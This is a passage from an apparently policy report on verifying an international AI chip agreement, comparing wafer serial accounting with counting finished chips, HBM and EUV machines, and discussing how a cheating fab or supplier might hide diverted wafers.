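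A colluding supplier could leave the extra wafers out of its records, and they would take little silicon to make. At 1 mm of crystal per wafer, 2,270 wafers need about 2.3 metres, or one and a half ingots of the size in the earlier example, while a plant making 600,000 wafers a year would use about 400 ingots. If 4 percent of its slices normally broke, the plant could hide the extra wafers by overstating breakage by less than a tenth, so inspectors would have to see the broken pieces. Baker's sketch also allows for permanent monitoring of the gates at highly centralised suppliers, which could catch unlisted boxes leaving the plant.

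Wafer accounting would not cover a hidden fab. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capacity as the obvious way to evade fab inspections. Missing serials could suggest that someone was supplying wafers to such a fab, but would not show where it was.

Two limits apply even if every declared company is honest. First, a country that grows and slices its own silicon outside the agreement could supply a hidden fab without any wafers going missing from anyone's list. Second, at the ratios reported in 1998, the example fab would use between 100,000 and 1.8 million test wafers a year, and some of them might be good enough to make chips on.

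### Wafers compared with chips, memory and machines

An agreement with a limited budget might get more from counting something other than wafers. No published study appears to compare all four counts, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how many items and companies each one involves.

| What inspectors count | Cost | Intrusiveness | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | High, with millions of chips at many sites | High, because inspectors need to enter data centres | How many declared chips exist and where they are |
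| HBM | Moderate, with three main makers | Moderate, because makers reveal output and customers | Roughly how many accelerators anyone could build with it |
| EUV lithography machines | Low, with few machines and one maker | Low, unless inspectors monitor their use | Which plants can make the most advanced chips, and a rough upper limit on output |
| Blank wafers | Low per wafer, but the count includes many non-AI products | Moderate, because fabs reveal starts and scrap for all products | Whether recorded silicon went into declared production |

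Finished chips are the closest to what an agreement would limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips would be less than ten times that of comparable nuclear inspections, and might even be lower. But inspectors can count only the chips they can find, so they would miss a processor that left the fab unrecorded and went to an unknown site.

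High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has a strong advantage over wafers as something to count because it has few uses outside AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes HBM and advanced packaging as made almost exclusively for AI. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of both in 2025, measured by value for HBM. Counting HBM would also help detect misdeclared products. If a fab secretly printed 100,000 processors, each designed for eight stacks of HBM, someone would need to obtain 800,000 stacks. The cheater could design a chip around ordinary memory instead, but it would probably perform worse.

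Memory also accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components. Its share rose from 52 to 63 percent over the period Epoch AI studied, while the share for processor dies stayed at about 13 to 14 percent. A large secret purchase of HBM would therefore be harder to hide in a company's accounts than a purchase of wafers for the processors.

Lithography machines are the easiest to count. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and each one is too large to move discreetly. But counting them limits output only loosely. Suppose one machine can do all the EUV steps for 70,000 wafers a year. The example fab would need nine machines, which could handle 630,000 wafers a year. Its spare capacity of 30,000 wafers would be 13 times what the secret 100,000 dies require. Counting machines could show that a fab existed and roughly how large it was, but could not detect the diversion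 of enough wafers to make those dies.

AI's share of wafers is growing, which weakens the main objection to counting them, that most have nothing to do with AI. TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. In a post republished by PulseAugur, SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers at about 60 percent in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, which also covers 5-nanometre wafers. If the forecast is right, inspectors of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would waste less effort on other products, and a cheat would have fewer phone processors to hide accelerators among.

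If an agreement could include only one count, it would be better to count finished chips or HBM than wafers. Wafer serials make more sense as a cross-check on those counts, because they come from a different company and exist before the fab has made anything. The extra cost could also be modest, since suppliers already mark wafers and many fabs already read the marks.

Suppose the example fab reports 3.18 million good accelerator dies in a year, but HBM makers have shipped enough memory for 3.28 million. The extra memory might be in a warehouse, or it might be in 100,000 secret processors. The wafer account would help inspectors decide where to look. If about 2,270 serials had no record of what happened to the wafer, inspectors would search for those wafers. If every serial had a complete record, they would check the fab's scrap, its reported yield and the products on its other wafers, and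 then the supplier's ingots.
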